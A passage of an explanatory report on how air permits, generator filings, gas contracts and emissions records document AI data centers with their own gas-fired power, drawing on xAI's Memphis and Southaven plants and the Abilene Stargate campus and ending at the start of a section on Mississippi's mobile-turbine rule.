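# Air permits, generator filings and gas contracts as records of AI data centers that make their own power

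## On-site power at AI data centers and the documents it generates

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Most data centers buy electricity from a utility and keep diesel generators for outages. Since 2024, however, a growing number of US developers have built their own power plants on site, usually burning natural gas. The industry calls this "behind the meter" because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter.

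xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (it merged with SpaceX in 2026 and now also goes by SpaceXAI), set the pattern in Memphis, Tennessee. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey by the market-intelligence firm Cleanview, dates the arrival of xAI's first mobile gas generators to June 2024 and the start of its first cluster of chips to early September.

A private power plant does not appear in the utility's records, but it leaves records elsewhere. Its owner needs a permit to emit pollutants and a supply of gas, and often leases the generators from another company. Regulators and outsiders can use air permits, generator registrations, leases, pipeline contracts and postings of gas deliveries to learn a good deal about an AI facility's size and when it started up, but less about what its owner uses it for.

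### Why developers build their own plants

AI data centers make their own power mainly because of the wait for a grid connection. Before a utility connects a very large customer, planners study which new transmission lines or transformers the connection would need, and these then have to be built. The wait can reach seven years in some regions, according to CSIS's *Large Load Reform*, and Thomas gives the same figure for northern Virginia. The utility AEP Ohio signed no new data center agreements between March 2023 and July 2025. In Virginia, the local utility told Vantage Data Centers that it could not connect one site for many years. Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines and has run the site entirely on them since September 2025, as Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports. It still plans to join the grid eventually.

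Waiting is expensive because an AI data center earns, by Thomas's estimate, $10–12 million a year for every megawatt (a million watts) of power it has. Microsoft's contract for 300 megawatts of computing in New Jersey falls within that range, at $17.4 billion over five years, or $11.6 million per megawatt per year. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the cost of a power plant for an off-grid campus with a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of computers at about $5 billion. On Thomas's figures, the site would take in that much in five or six months. Holbrook and colleagues, who work for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate 20 days. Their figure is shorter because they count what an AI company can earn by selling its models' output, while Thomas counts roughly what it pays to rent the computers. The 20-day figure generously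 assumes that paying customers use the whole site, but even the slower payback makes an inefficient power plant look cheap next to a seven-year wait.

Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, applied the same reasoning in a model that added the value of computing lost during construction to the ordinary cost of electricity from each source. Speed mattered more than the unit cost of energy. Solar panels with batteries, wired for direct current, were cheapest in 85 percent of US locations, or 55 percent if gas plants could be built faster. Even so, more than 80 percent of announced on-site generation would rely on gas, according to S&P Global. This helps researchers who use permits and contracts to study these sites, since a site running on solar and batteries would need neither a gas contract nor a turbine permit.

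### Capacity, load and fuel

Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used, measured here in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW). Energy is power multiplied by time, so one megawatt for one hour is one megawatt-hour, or 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

Nameplate capacity is the figure that appears most often in permits. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) defines it as the most a generator can produce without exceeding its design thermal limits, and the manufacturer sets it. Vantage's eight turbines have a nameplate capacity of 16.5 MW each, so the plant has 132 MW. Load is the power the facility draws at a given moment. It is usually well below installed capacity because developers buy spare generators to keep the computers running if one fails, and the computers rarely all run at full power at the same time.

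Heat rate is the fuel energy, in British thermal units (Btu), that a plant uses to generate one kilowatt-hour of electricity, according to EIA's *What is the efficiency of different types of power plants?* One Btu warms a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. A kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 Btu, so a generator with a heat rate of 3,412 would convert all of its fuel energy into electricity.

Gas-fired generators, on average, waste more than half the energy in their fuel. For 2015, EIA's *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and Energy Source* gives US averages of 11,302 Btu per kilowatt-hour for gas turbines, 9,322 for gas-burning piston engines and 7,655 for combined-cycle plants, or efficiencies of roughly 30, 37 and 45 percent. These are old averages for the national fleet, and the model at a particular site may differ a good deal.

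Gas contracts usually list quantities in MMBtu (one million Btu, or about 970 cubic feet of gas). Anyone who knows the heat rate can estimate megawatts from a contract quantity.

### The machines

A simple-cycle gas turbine burns gas in compressed air, uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator, and then releases the remaining heat. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to make steam for a second turbine, so it needs less fuel for the same output. A utility building a plant to run all day would normally choose combined cycle, but data center developers mostly can't wait for it. Newkirk and colleagues cite waiting lists of four to seven years for new turbines. Developers therefore buy smaller units, many based on jet engines. GE Vernova's TM2500 is a 35 MW unit mounted on a trailer, and GE says it can install one in 14 days.

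Piston engines ("reciprocating engines" in most filings) are much smaller, from about 0.5 to 20 MW each in Holbrook and colleagues' classification, so a campus needs a great many. Meta's planned plant in El Paso, Texas, has 813 generators of 450 kilowatts each, for a total of 366 MW. Some of the larger engines can start and reach full output in about seven seconds, which suits AI work because its power demand rises and falls abruptly. Many sites also add batteries to handle these swings.

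Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit far less of the nitrogen oxides (NOx) that usually determine which permit a generator needs. At Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus for Oracle and OpenAI, the developers withdrew their air permit applications for turbines in April 2026 and switched to up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells.

Diesel generators supply backup power, so they run only during tests or when the main supply fails, while prime-power generators run the facility day to day. Confusing the two leads to very large mistakes. Three hundred megawatts of diesel engines at a grid-fed site may generate almost nothing in a year, while the same capacity in prime-power turbines could supply a whole campus. Generators can also switch from prime power to backup. Many developers treat on-site gas as a bridge until the utility delivers a connection,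 after which the generators become the backup. Holbrook and colleagues say xAI's first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, made this change.

### How much the grid still supplies

An off-grid site has no working connection to the utility. Many sites with their own plants do have one, and the utility's meter then records only part of their load. Holbrook and colleagues consider a data center that draws 1,000 MW. With 250 MW of its own generation, it would take the other 750 MW from the grid, and a utility would have a fair idea of its size. With 1,200 MW of generation and a grid connection limited to 250 MW, it would have to generate at least three-quarters of its full load itself.

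Netting can further obscure how much power a data center uses. In May 2026 Texas regulators approved an arrangement in Freestone County that nets a 760 MW data center against a 1,099 MW gas plant at the same grid connection. If both ran at full capacity, a net 339 MW would flow to the grid, and the site would look like a modest power station from that connection.

### How much on-site gas power exists

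Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects, counted 189 GW of US gas-fired capacity in development to power data centers directly, as Martos (2026) reported in August. The figure was 97 GW at the end of 2025, according to Down To Earth. Only 16.9 GW of the 189, about 9 percent, was under construction. More than half of the data center projects had no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter had no start year. The count covers plants of 50 MW or more that primarily serve data centers, including dedicated plants that are not behind the meter, so it covers somewhat more than on-site generation.

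Other counts differ, partly because they measure different things. Holbrook and colleagues count only binding equipment orders and arrive at 75 GW. Cleanview counted about 90 GW of announced projects in June 2026, with roughly 2 GW operating and 1.1 GW under construction. By October the total had passed 100 GW, and Thomas (2026) wrote in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that operating capacity had nearly doubled and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled, which would imply about 4 GW of each. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), however, attributes to Cleanview figures of 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction. The 15.8 GW figure is hard to reconcile with a fourfold rise from 1.1 GW. The gap may arise because Cleanview's June survey used "under construction" in two senses, one for the power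 plant itself and the other for any part of the data center.

Most of the 189 GW will probably never run. Human Progress, quoting Axios, gives Thomas's estimate that about 30 percent of proposed US gas projects have historically reached operation. At that rate, about 57 GW would run. S&P Global expects on-site plants to support 22–32 GW of data center demand through the end of the decade. The 57 GW is capacity and the 22–32 GW is load, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks.

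xAI had most of the on-site generating capacity operating at AI data centers in mid-2026. Thomas credits it with 1,498 of the 1,990 MW, spread over Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Colossus 2 draws most of its power from turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI's total is not settled, because *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts Southaven alone at about 1.5 GW in May.

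### Electricity as a sign of AI training

Electricity use can help show where the largest AI models are trained, because training one takes a huge amount of computing and therefore power. Newkirk and colleagues describe large training runs as lasting months, with servers drawing on average 70–80 percent of their rated maximum. Demand fluctuates within milliseconds but stays flat from hour to hour and day to day. Power demand also gives a rough estimate of the number of chips. In their model, a site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers that peak at 8.5 kilowatts each, or about 106 MW in total. Cooling, other overhead and a 5 percent margin bring the design load to about 131 MW. A big training run would appear as a steady load of that size over several months, though other work can produce the same pattern.

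When a data center buys its power from the grid, the utility's billing data shows how much electricity it uses. The utility might not share that data, but a regulator could ask for it. Aldern (2026) points out in *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* that operators are reluctant to disclose the electricity use of individual facilities. An off-grid site buys no electricity from a utility, so no billing data exists for it.

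Power plant reports don't necessarily fill the gap either. Two Tennessee Valley Authority gas plants near Southaven report hourly emissions to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but xAI's turbines, which totaled about 1.8 GW by July 2026, have no public hourly emissions reports. Qiang and colleagues instead used satellite readings of pollution, state regulatory documents, securities filings, gas transport contracts and scheduled gas deliveries.

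### The main types of record

Permits and pipeline applications normally come first, often a year or more before a plant makes power, and operating data come last. Air permits tend to be the most informative about equipment. Thomas found that they often list turbine models and capacities, which press releases leave vague. The federal generator registrations, which Catalyst Cooperative compiles into a yearly table, arrive annually. Temporary turbines disrupt this order. The first units reached Southaven in August 2025, but Mississippi didn't approve the air permit for the permanent plant until March 2026.

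| Record | Who files, and with whom | What triggers it | When it appears, relative to first operation | What it states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline construction application | Pipeline company or developer, with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) or, within Texas, the state Railroad Commission | A new gas line to the site | Often a year or more before; 19 months for one Louisiana line | Route, pipe size, daily capacity, planned start date |
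| Air permit for a permanent plant | Plant owner, often through a subsidiary, with the state or county air agency | Building a plant whose possible emissions exceed the state's cutoff | Normally before construction | Number, model and capacity of units; emission limits |
| State siting approval | Developer, with a body such as the Ohio Power Siting Board | Building a large plant in a state that requires approval | Before construction | Location, technology, capacity |
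| Diesel backup permit | Data center operator, with the state air agency | Installing engines above the state's cutoff, in Virginia 40 tons of NOx a year | Before installation | Number and size of engines; limits on their use |
| Temporary turbine authorization | Operator, with the state air agency | Bringing in mobile units for a short stay, under 12 months in Mississippi | Around the time the units arrive, sometimes in place of a permit | Planned stay; sometimes the units on site |
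| Securities filing | Listed lessors, suppliers and data center companies, with the Securities and Exchange Commission | Periodic reporting or a major deal | Before or after | Contract length, equipment leased, money committed |
| Index of customers | Interstate pipeline, with FERC | A firm contract to ship gas | Quarterly; can come before or after | Shipper's name and contract quantity |
| Gas delivery posting | Interstate pipeline, on its public website | Scheduling gas to a delivery point | Daily, from the first gas onward | Quantity scheduled |
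| Hourly emissions report | Plant operator, with EPA | Running a plant that federal monitoring rules cover | After | Emissions for each hour |
| Generator registration (forms EIA-860 and EIA-923) | Plant owner or operator, with EIA | Owning or running a plant that the reporting rules cover | Yearly; planned units can appear before | Capacity of each generator; electricity made and fuel burned |

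## Air permits for permanent turbine plants

Anyone who builds a large gas-fired power plant in the United States needs an air pollution permit, and the application must describe the plant in some detail. This applies whether the plant sells its power or supplies a single data center next door. The federal Clean Air Act requires these permits, but states and counties issue most of them: the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) for Southaven, the Shelby County Health Department for Memphis, and the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality for Abilene.

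### From application to operating permit

A large turbine plant normally goes through these steps:

1. The developer's consultants agree with regulators on how to model the spread of the exhaust. These exchanges can surface before any application. In May 2025, according to the unsigned compilation *xAI Colossus Memphis*, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that represents opponents of xAI's plants, disclosed correspondence with EPA about modeling 40 to 90 turbines at another Memphis site.
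2. The developer files an application that lists every turbine and adds up the pollution they could emit.
3. The agency checks the sum and decides whether the project needs a major or a minor source permit.
4. The agency publishes a draft and takes comments, usually for 30 days, sometimes with a hearing.
5. The agency, or a board above it, decides. Mississippi held its hearing on the Southaven plant on February 17, 2026, and the state's permit board approved the plant on March 10.
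6. The developer builds. It may not start on the turbines before it has the permit. Federal rules give it 15 days after a turbine first starts to notify the agency.
7. A testing contractor measures the exhaust in the stack. The deadline is 60 days after the turbine reaches full output, and no more than 180 days after it first starts.
8. A plant with larger emissions also gets an operating permit, which gathers all its obligations in one document and lasts five years.

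The start-up notice in step 6 is the best of these documents for dating a facility, though few agencies make it easy to find.

How much warning an outsider gets depends mostly on the state and the type of permit. Federal law allows an agency a year to decide on a complete major source application. Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026) reports that Texas often approves gas plants of up to 500 MW for data centers within a month. Misae Gas Power applied on December 23 to install 206 generators totaling 519 MW at a data center outside San Antonio and received its permit in January. These quick approvals are minor source permits. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* found that Texas grants them to AI data centers with no public notice, so outsiders have to know to look for the file.

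Public notices can be easy to miss elsewhere too. In 2016, EPA revised its rules to let agencies post notices online instead of in newspapers, and the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *State of Mississippi SIP Revision Prehearing DRAFT Technical Support Document* (2023) set out matching changes to the state's rules.

### Potential to emit and the thresholds

The choice between a major and a minor permit turns on the plant's potential to emit: the most pollution it could release in a year at full operation, after any legally enforceable limits. The calculation is a multiplication:

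NOx in tons per year = heat input (MMBtu per hour) × pounds of NOx per MMBtu × hours per year ÷ 2,000

Heat input is the fuel the turbines burn at full output. The hours are 8,760, a full year, unless the company accepts fewer. The emission rate comes from the manufacturer or from a limit the company agrees to meet. Permits usually give it in parts per million (ppm) of the dry exhaust, adjusted to 15 percent oxygen so that a plant can't comply by diluting the exhaust with air. For natural gas, 1 ppm equals about 0.0037 pounds per MMBtu.

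The applicant then compares the result with the federal thresholds:

| Requirement | NOx threshold, tons per year |
|---|---|
| Major source permit (PSD) for simple-cycle turbines or piston engines | 250 |
| Major source permit (PSD) for large combined-cycle plants | 100 |
| PSD review of an expansion, where the site is already a major source | 40 |
| Major source permit in an area that fails the federal ozone standard | 100, falling to 10 in the worst areas |
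| Federal operating permit | 100, lower in areas with serious ozone problems |

A plant is a major source if its emissions of any single pollutant exceed the threshold. Carbon dioxide would put almost every gas plant over, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that greenhouse gases alone can't make a plant a major source.

Developers have good reason to stay below 250 tons, because a major source has to model its effect on local air and use the "best available control technology", which the agency determines case by case. In their complaint against xAI, NAACP lawyers stress that the owner must apply those controls for as long as the plant operates.

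### How a company stays below 250 tons

A 100 MW plant with a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour burns 1,000 MMBtu an hour at full output. If its turbines emit 25 ppm of NOx, the plant releases 92 pounds an hour, or 403 tons in a year of nonstop running, and it needs a PSD permit.

The company can stay below the threshold by accepting a cap of 5,400 operating hours a year, which lowers total emissions to 249 tons, or an equivalent fuel cap of 5.4 million MMBtu a year. It can instead install SCR and accept a limit of 2 ppm, which would let the plant run all year and emit only 32 tons.

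At 2 ppm, a company could run about 770 MW of such turbines year-round before reaching 250 tons. The practical limit is somewhat lower because turbines emit more while starting up. "Minor source" refers to how much a plant pollutes, so a plant classified that way can still be large.

An outsider can partly infer how a company expects to run a plant from the kind of cap it accepts. With a cap of 5,400 hours a year, the 100 MW plant can average at most 62 MW over the year, so it couldn't supply a steady 100 MW training load by itself. A cap of a few hundred hours suggests backup power. A cap on the whole site's fuel or emissions is less informative, since the operator can run some units hard and rest others. Having no cap on hours is the least informative, because a developer that can afford SCR will ask for all 8,760 hours whether or not it plans to use them.

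Regulators call a plant that is minor only because of such a limit a "synthetic minor", and they sometimes put the label on the permit's front page. The Alabama Department of Environmental Management issued a *Synthetic Minor Operating Permit* (2025) to DOTIER, LLC, for a data center in Montgomery with emergency diesel engines of more than 3,000 horsepower. The title alone shows that the engines would cross a threshold if DOTIER ran them without restriction.

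### What an application discloses

The files for the Longhorn Data Center in Abilene, the campus of OpenAI's Stargate project, show what a developer has to state in writing. The examples below come from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's draft *Federal Operating Permit* and related applications to the commission, except where they name Colossus 1 or Southaven.

| Item | Example | Use to an outsider |
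|---|---|---|
| Owner | Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association | A name to search for in other records |
| Location | 32.50792, −99.77722 | Matching with satellite images and pipelines |
| Make, model and number | Five GE LM2500 turbines | Nameplate capacity |
| Capacity | 34.1 MW each | Upper limit on output |
| Heat input | A field on the state's turbine form | Gas use at full output |
| Fuel | Natural gas; diesel as an alternative | Whether the plant can run without its pipeline |
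| Operating hours | At most 200 hours a year on diesel | Prime or backup use |
| Controls | SCR at Colossus 1 and Southaven | Whether long running is legally possible |
| Schedule | Construction date of each turbine | Earliest start of operation |

On its turbine form, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (2025) also asks for the "service type" and the NOx standard that applies to each unit.

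If the capacity is missing, it can be estimated from the pollution totals. Carbon dioxide works best because control equipment hardly affects it. Burning an MMBtu of gas releases about 117 pounds. Fermi America's Project Matador, planned in Texas, could release up to 24 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Route Fifty. That equals burning 46,800 MMBtu an hour all year, enough for about 4.7 GW at a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kWh. At the average combined-cycle heat rate of 7,655, it would be enough for 6.1 GW, so guessing the heat rate can put the estimate off by more than a gigawatt.

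Applications also change. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality warns in its *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR)* that the information may change during technical review and that the summary is not enforceable. The final permit is a safer source, but it shows only what the owner may build.

### Colossus 1: a minor permit for 247 MW

Shelby County issued its permit for Colossus 1 on July 2, 2025, to CTC Property LLC, an xAI affiliate. The permit covers 15 Solar SMT-130 turbines. Qiang and colleagues report that xAI must fit all of them with SCR and meet a 2 ppm limit. Particle's *xAI Wins Permit to Operate Gas Turbines at Memphis Supercomputer Site*, a news summary, gives their total capacity as 247 MW.

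The compilation *xAI Colossus Memphis* quotes the county's review as putting potential NOx emissions at 87.14 tons a year, far below the 250-ton threshold for a major source. That figure fits turbines that run all year. At a heat rate of 10,000 Btu/kWh, 247 MW of turbines burn 2,470 MMBtu an hour, and at 2 ppm they would emit about 80 tons in 8,760 hours. Start-ups or a slightly worse heat rate would easily account for the rest. SCR keeps the plant a minor source, since the same turbines could emit about 1,000 tons at 25 ppm.

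The Greater Memphis Chamber described the 15 turbines as a "secondary emergency backup power source". xAI may well have meant to use them that way, but the tonnage would also allow prime power. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* published thermal drone images from late January 2026 showing some of the permitted turbines running. Images from one visit aren't enough to distinguish daily use from a test or a few hours of grid trouble, but the operator's logs could be. Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reported that xAI has to record the date, time and length of every start-up and shutdown. According to Particle, xAI must also report twice a year and keep its monitoring records for five years.

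Opponents argued that the county should never have treated the site as a minor source. They said in their appeal that when the county issued the permit, xAI was already running at least 11 other turbines there without one, and that these alone could emit 560 tons of NOx a year. If the county had counted them, the site would already have been a major source, and another 87 tons would have been well over the 40-ton threshold for an expansion. The county's air board never ruled on this argument. According to the compilation, it voted 6 to 1 to dismiss the appeal as moot because xAI said the extra turbines were gone. *While board finds xAI's air emissions permit valid* (Hardiman, 2025) reported that the board was skeptical of the turbines and might seek a change of policy.

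The 2025 permit soon overstated the plant's size. The Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* (2026), dated April 7, announced that CTC had asked to convert its construction permit into an operating permit and to cut the number of turbines from 15 to 12. If the size of each turbine is unchanged, that reduces the plant's capacity from 247 MW to about 198 MW. The notice doesn't mention xAI, data centers or megawatts, and anyone who wanted to see the application had to visit the county's office during business hours.

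### Southaven: a major permit for 1.2 GW

MZX Tech's PSD permit, dated March 11, 2026, covers 41 turbines at Southaven. Qiang and colleagues put the plant's capacity at about 1,240 MW, or 30 MW per turbine. MZX must use SCR, monitor NOx continuously and limit ammonia slip, the unreacted ammonia that escapes from the SCR equipment.

Here SCR wasn't enough to keep the plant a minor source. Qiang and colleagues estimated that the temporary turbines at the site emit about 1,900 metric tons of NOx a year, roughly five times the combined limit for the permanent ones. That puts the limit near 380 metric tons, or about 420 US tons. MZX could have stayed under 250 US tons by agreeing to run the turbines about 60 percent of the time. It went through the slower PSD process instead, which is decent evidence that it wants to run the plant nearly nonstop. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight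 xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* likewise describes the 41 turbines as units that will operate continuously.

The greenhouse gas figure fits as well. Floodlight reports that xAI's application puts the plant's potential emissions at more than 6 million tons a year. By the same conversion used for Fermi, the fuel that emits 6 million tons could generate 1,170 MW all year at a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kWh.

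NOx limits give a rougher estimate of capacity. Assuming 2 ppm and year-round operation, the limits imply about 1,300 MW at Southaven and 270 MW at Colossus 1, both within 10% of the capacities that other sources give. This method works only if the ppm limit is known and it is reasonable to assume that the plant runs all year.

### The challenge to the Southaven permit

This permit drew more hostile attention than most air permits do. Commenters told MDEQ that its draft underestimated the plant's pollution and left out the unpermitted turbines already on the site, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. The NAACP argued in its comment on the draft that approval would put development ahead of the health and civil rights of nearby residents. On April 9, the NAACP (2026) announced that the Southern Environmental Law Center had appealed the board's approval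 of the permit on behalf of the NAACP and two local groups.

Jaricus Whitlock of MDEQ, the state regulator, responded that modeling showed the area would stay within national air standards, and that both MDEQ's modelers and EPA's regional office had scrutinized the analysis, according to Our Tupelo's *State board approves xAI permit, Southaven community left with dread*. Stribling's *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven* reported that the board had approved the permit unanimously. The board heard testimony on the appeal on November 9 and 10, 2026, and upheld its decision, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Regulators Uphold Permit Authorizing Permanent Turbines at SpaceX Southaven Plant* (2026).

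The board's decision to affirm the permit gives some reason to trust the permit's figures, but the board was reviewing its own permit. The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* described the outcome as the agency ruling "in favor of itself". The board also had no measurements from the finished plant, because MZX was still building it.

MDEQ left the temporary turbines out of the permit because, in its view, they needed no construction permit. Whatever the law required, the opponents who objected to this had a strong point about air pollution. By mid-2026 the temporary turbines were emitting about five times as much NOx as the permanent turbines are allowed to emit, so the permit's total was far below the site's actual pollution that summer.

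It is harder to judge whether the state underestimated the new turbines' own emissions. An underestimate would have different consequences from an omission, because MZX must monitor NOx continuously and would violate its permit if it exceeded the limits. Evidence from Texas suggests that 2 ppm is realistic for turbines with SCR, although the Texas turbines are different machines.

The dispute matters little for estimating the facility's size, because the NAACP's comment uses the same 41 turbines and roughly 1,200 MW as everyone else. The two sides disagreed about emission rates, modeling and which turbines to count, but neither disputed the equipment list. A developer also has little reason to leave turbines off that list, because it would then lack permission for them.

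### Abilene: small permits first

Stargate's developers started in 2024 with minor permits for 10 gas turbines and 62 backup diesel generators, according to the Texas Tribune. They used "standard permits" and "permits by rule". The state writes the conditions for these permits in advance, and the company shows that its equipment meets them. The turbines have registration number 177263.

Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists the first phase at 360.5 MW, from GE LM2500 and Solar Titan 350 turbines. Five LM2500s at 34.1 MW each account for 170.5 MW, so the five Titan 350s must supply the remaining 190 MW, or 38 MW each. Unlike a press release, an air permit file makes this kind of cross-check possible.

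Crusoe Energy Systems, the campus's developer, later applied for a PSD permit for additional generation, and Global Energy Monitor lists another 1,398 MW in planning, with a start in 2027. The original minor permits covered about a fifth of the gas capacity now planned, so early permits can be accurate and still be a poor guide to a site's eventual capacity.

The company names on the filings also changed. *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025) notified the state that the operating permit application had passed to Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association on June 24, 2025. Crusoe's application uses a different company name but the same coordinates and state site number, RN112029061, so searching by site number is safer than searching by company. An industry search for power plants could miss the site because the draft operating permit classes it as "Data Processing,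 Hosting, and Related Services".

The draft also suggests roughly how much the site could emit. A site that needs a federal operating permit but has no PSD permit normally has the potential to emit between 100 and 250 tons a year of its worst pollutant. The owner has to comply with "certified registrations", which turn its emission estimates into enforceable limits. If changes at the site take emissions over the major source thresholds, the owner has to apply to revise the permit.

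In a separate application, the owner asked the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to let the five LM2500s burn diesel for up to 200 hours in any 12 months. That is about eight days, which would add little to a plant's normal fuel supply but could keep the turbines running if the gas failed. The request therefore suggests that the owner wants these turbines available in an emergency. It doesn't show whether they also run on ordinary days.

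The stack tests are the most valuable papers in the Abilene file. In 2026 a contractor, Air Hygiene International, tested Units 1 to 5, 7 and 8. A turbine must be running to be tested, so the reports prove that at least seven of the ten had operated. Those seven total between 246 and 259 MW, depending on their models. If the owner met the test deadlines, each turbine first started within the 180 days before its test.

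Qiang and colleagues used the results to check emission rates. The seven turbines released about 0.02 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour, half the rate implied by a 2 ppm limit. A stack test lasts only hours, under steady conditions that the operator has prepared for, so it may understate emissions from a turbine that starts and stops often. Still, a measured rate is much better evidence than the rate a manufacturer promises, and researchers can apply it to the same model at another site. Qiang and colleagues did this with a different machine, GE's TM2500. Two TM2500s at a California plant had tested at 0.36 and 0.38 kilograms per megawatt-hour, and the estimates for Southaven use 0.36.

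### Records after the permit

Once a plant is running, regulators require evidence of what it emits. Most of these requirements are the same whether or not the plant sells electricity, but the most detailed one applies or not depending on whether it does.

| Record | Must a plant that sells no power file it? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up notice and stack test | Yes, for all but very small new turbines | In force; EPA updated the turbine standards in January 2026 |
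| Continuous NOx monitoring | Only if its permit or the turbine standards require it | Required at Southaven |
| Annual emission statement | Yes, above the state's cutoff | In force |
| Yearly greenhouse gas report to EPA | Yes, above 25,000 metric tons | In doubt; EPA proposed in 2025 to end it for most industries |
| Hourly data to EPA | Generally no | In force for plants that sell power |

Outsiders may see little of the data from continuous monitoring. A monitor at Southaven will show MDEQ hour by hour which turbines are running. But concentration in ppm is a poor measure of output, because a well-controlled turbine can emit nearly the same ppm at 70 percent load as at 100, so a regulator would also want the fuel flow. The data reach the state in periodic reports, and the public may have to request them. According to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, Shelby County didn't require continuous NOx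 monitoring at Colossus 1.

Texas requires Longhorn to file an annual emissions inventory. These inventories give the tons a plant actually released, often with operating hours or fuel use, so they are a better guide than any permit to how much the plant ran. But each figure covers a whole year and arrives months after the year ends. EPA's national inventory is even slower, because EPA collects data on most plants only every third year. Inventories can also leave out whole groups of turbines. Qiang and colleagues found that Mississippi's draft ozone plan for the county around Southaven, which projects emissions through 2036, doesn't include the temporary fleet.

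Greenhouse gas reports would be more useful, because a reader can calculate the fuel burned, and therefore the average output, from the carbon dioxide reported. The reporting threshold of 25,000 metric tons a year is also low enough that a gas plant with a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kWh reaches it at an average output of little more than 5 MW. But in September 2025 EPA proposed to end the reporting requirement for nearly all industries after the 2024 data, and most of the large AI plants started up after 2024.

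EPA's hourly database would be the best record of an AI facility's power use, because it gives electricity output and fuel burned for each generating unit. Most of its data come from the Acid Rain Program and the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, which are both broadly limited to generators above 25 MW that produce electricity for sale. A turbine the size of those at Colossus 1, about 16.5 MW, would usually be too small to be covered. The larger units planned for Southaven would not be covered because they serve only xAI, unless a transfer of power from MZX Tech to its parent counts as a sale. If an owner later sells surplus power to the grid, the rules could apply to its larger turbines, and their hourly output would then become public.

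## The legal status of temporary and mobile turbines

A turbine needs an air permit only if it counts as a stationary source, so the agency has no permit file for a turbine it treats as mobile. By November 2025, 18 trailer-mounted turbines in Southaven were powering Colossus 2 without a permit because Mississippi regarded them as mobile. A federal judge ruled on October 30, 2026, that they were not mobile. But the judge was interpreting one state's rules, and EPA is working on a federal rule that could let some turbines count as mobile.

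### Stationary sources and nonroad engines

Under the Clean Air Act, a stationary source such as a power plant needs a permit for the place where it operates. For a mobile source, such as a truck or a bulldozer, EPA sets limits that the manufacturer has to meet before selling the engine, instead of requiring a site permit. Government records therefore show what stationary equipment is at an address, but for mobile sources they describe only the engine model and not where each engine is used.

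Some machines, such as a diesel generator towed to a construction site, travel between sites but stand still while they work. Many of these are "nonroad engines", which the law classes as mobile. The first part of EPA's definition (40 CFR 1068.30) covers internal combustion engines that propel themselves, move while working or are simply portable. Wheels, skids, carrying handles or a trailer all indicate portability. A gas turbine burns its fuel internally, so a turbine on a trailer could qualify under this part of the definition.

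Two exclusions then narrow the definition:

1. An engine isn't nonroad if it is subject to a federal new source performance standard. These are emission limits that EPA sets, under section 111 of the Clean Air Act, for each category of new stationary equipment.
2. A portable engine isn't nonroad if it stays, or will stay, at one location for more than 12 consecutive months. If the owner replaces it with another engine that does the same job, the time of both counts, so swapping machines doesn't restart the clock.

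The first exclusion matters more than the twelve-month rule, although most public argument about xAI's turbines has been about that rule. EPA has a performance standard for gas turbines that burn at least 10 MMBtu an hour, which is only about 1 MW of capacity. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the standard's definition of "stationary." A turbine is stationary if it neither propels itself nor moves while working, but it may "be mounted on a vehicle for portability."

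A large turbine on a trailer is stationary under the performance standard. Because the standard applies to it, the turbine can't be a nonroad engine, no matter how many months it stays. This argument is the core of the NAACP's case, and it is hard to find a basis for rejecting it in the text of the two definitions.

### Shelby County's reading

While xAI was starting up Colossus 1, the Shelby County Health Department took the position that portable turbines needed no permit if they stayed for 364 days or less. This position roughly matches the twelve-month rule but omits its exclusion for equipment already covered by a federal standard.

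Under the county's reading, it also mattered whether time was counted for each turbine or for the whole site. By the time the county issued its permit, the site had used portable generators for more than a year, even if no single machine had stayed that long. Under the federal definition, an operator has to add a replacement engine's time on site to that of the engine it replaced.

The permit treated the Solar SMT-130 turbines at Colossus 1 in Tennessee as stationary equipment. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) points out that some of the Southaven turbines, a few miles away in Mississippi, are the same model. For a time, though, the ones in Southaven counted as mobile sources.

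### Mississippi's letter and Rule 2.13.D

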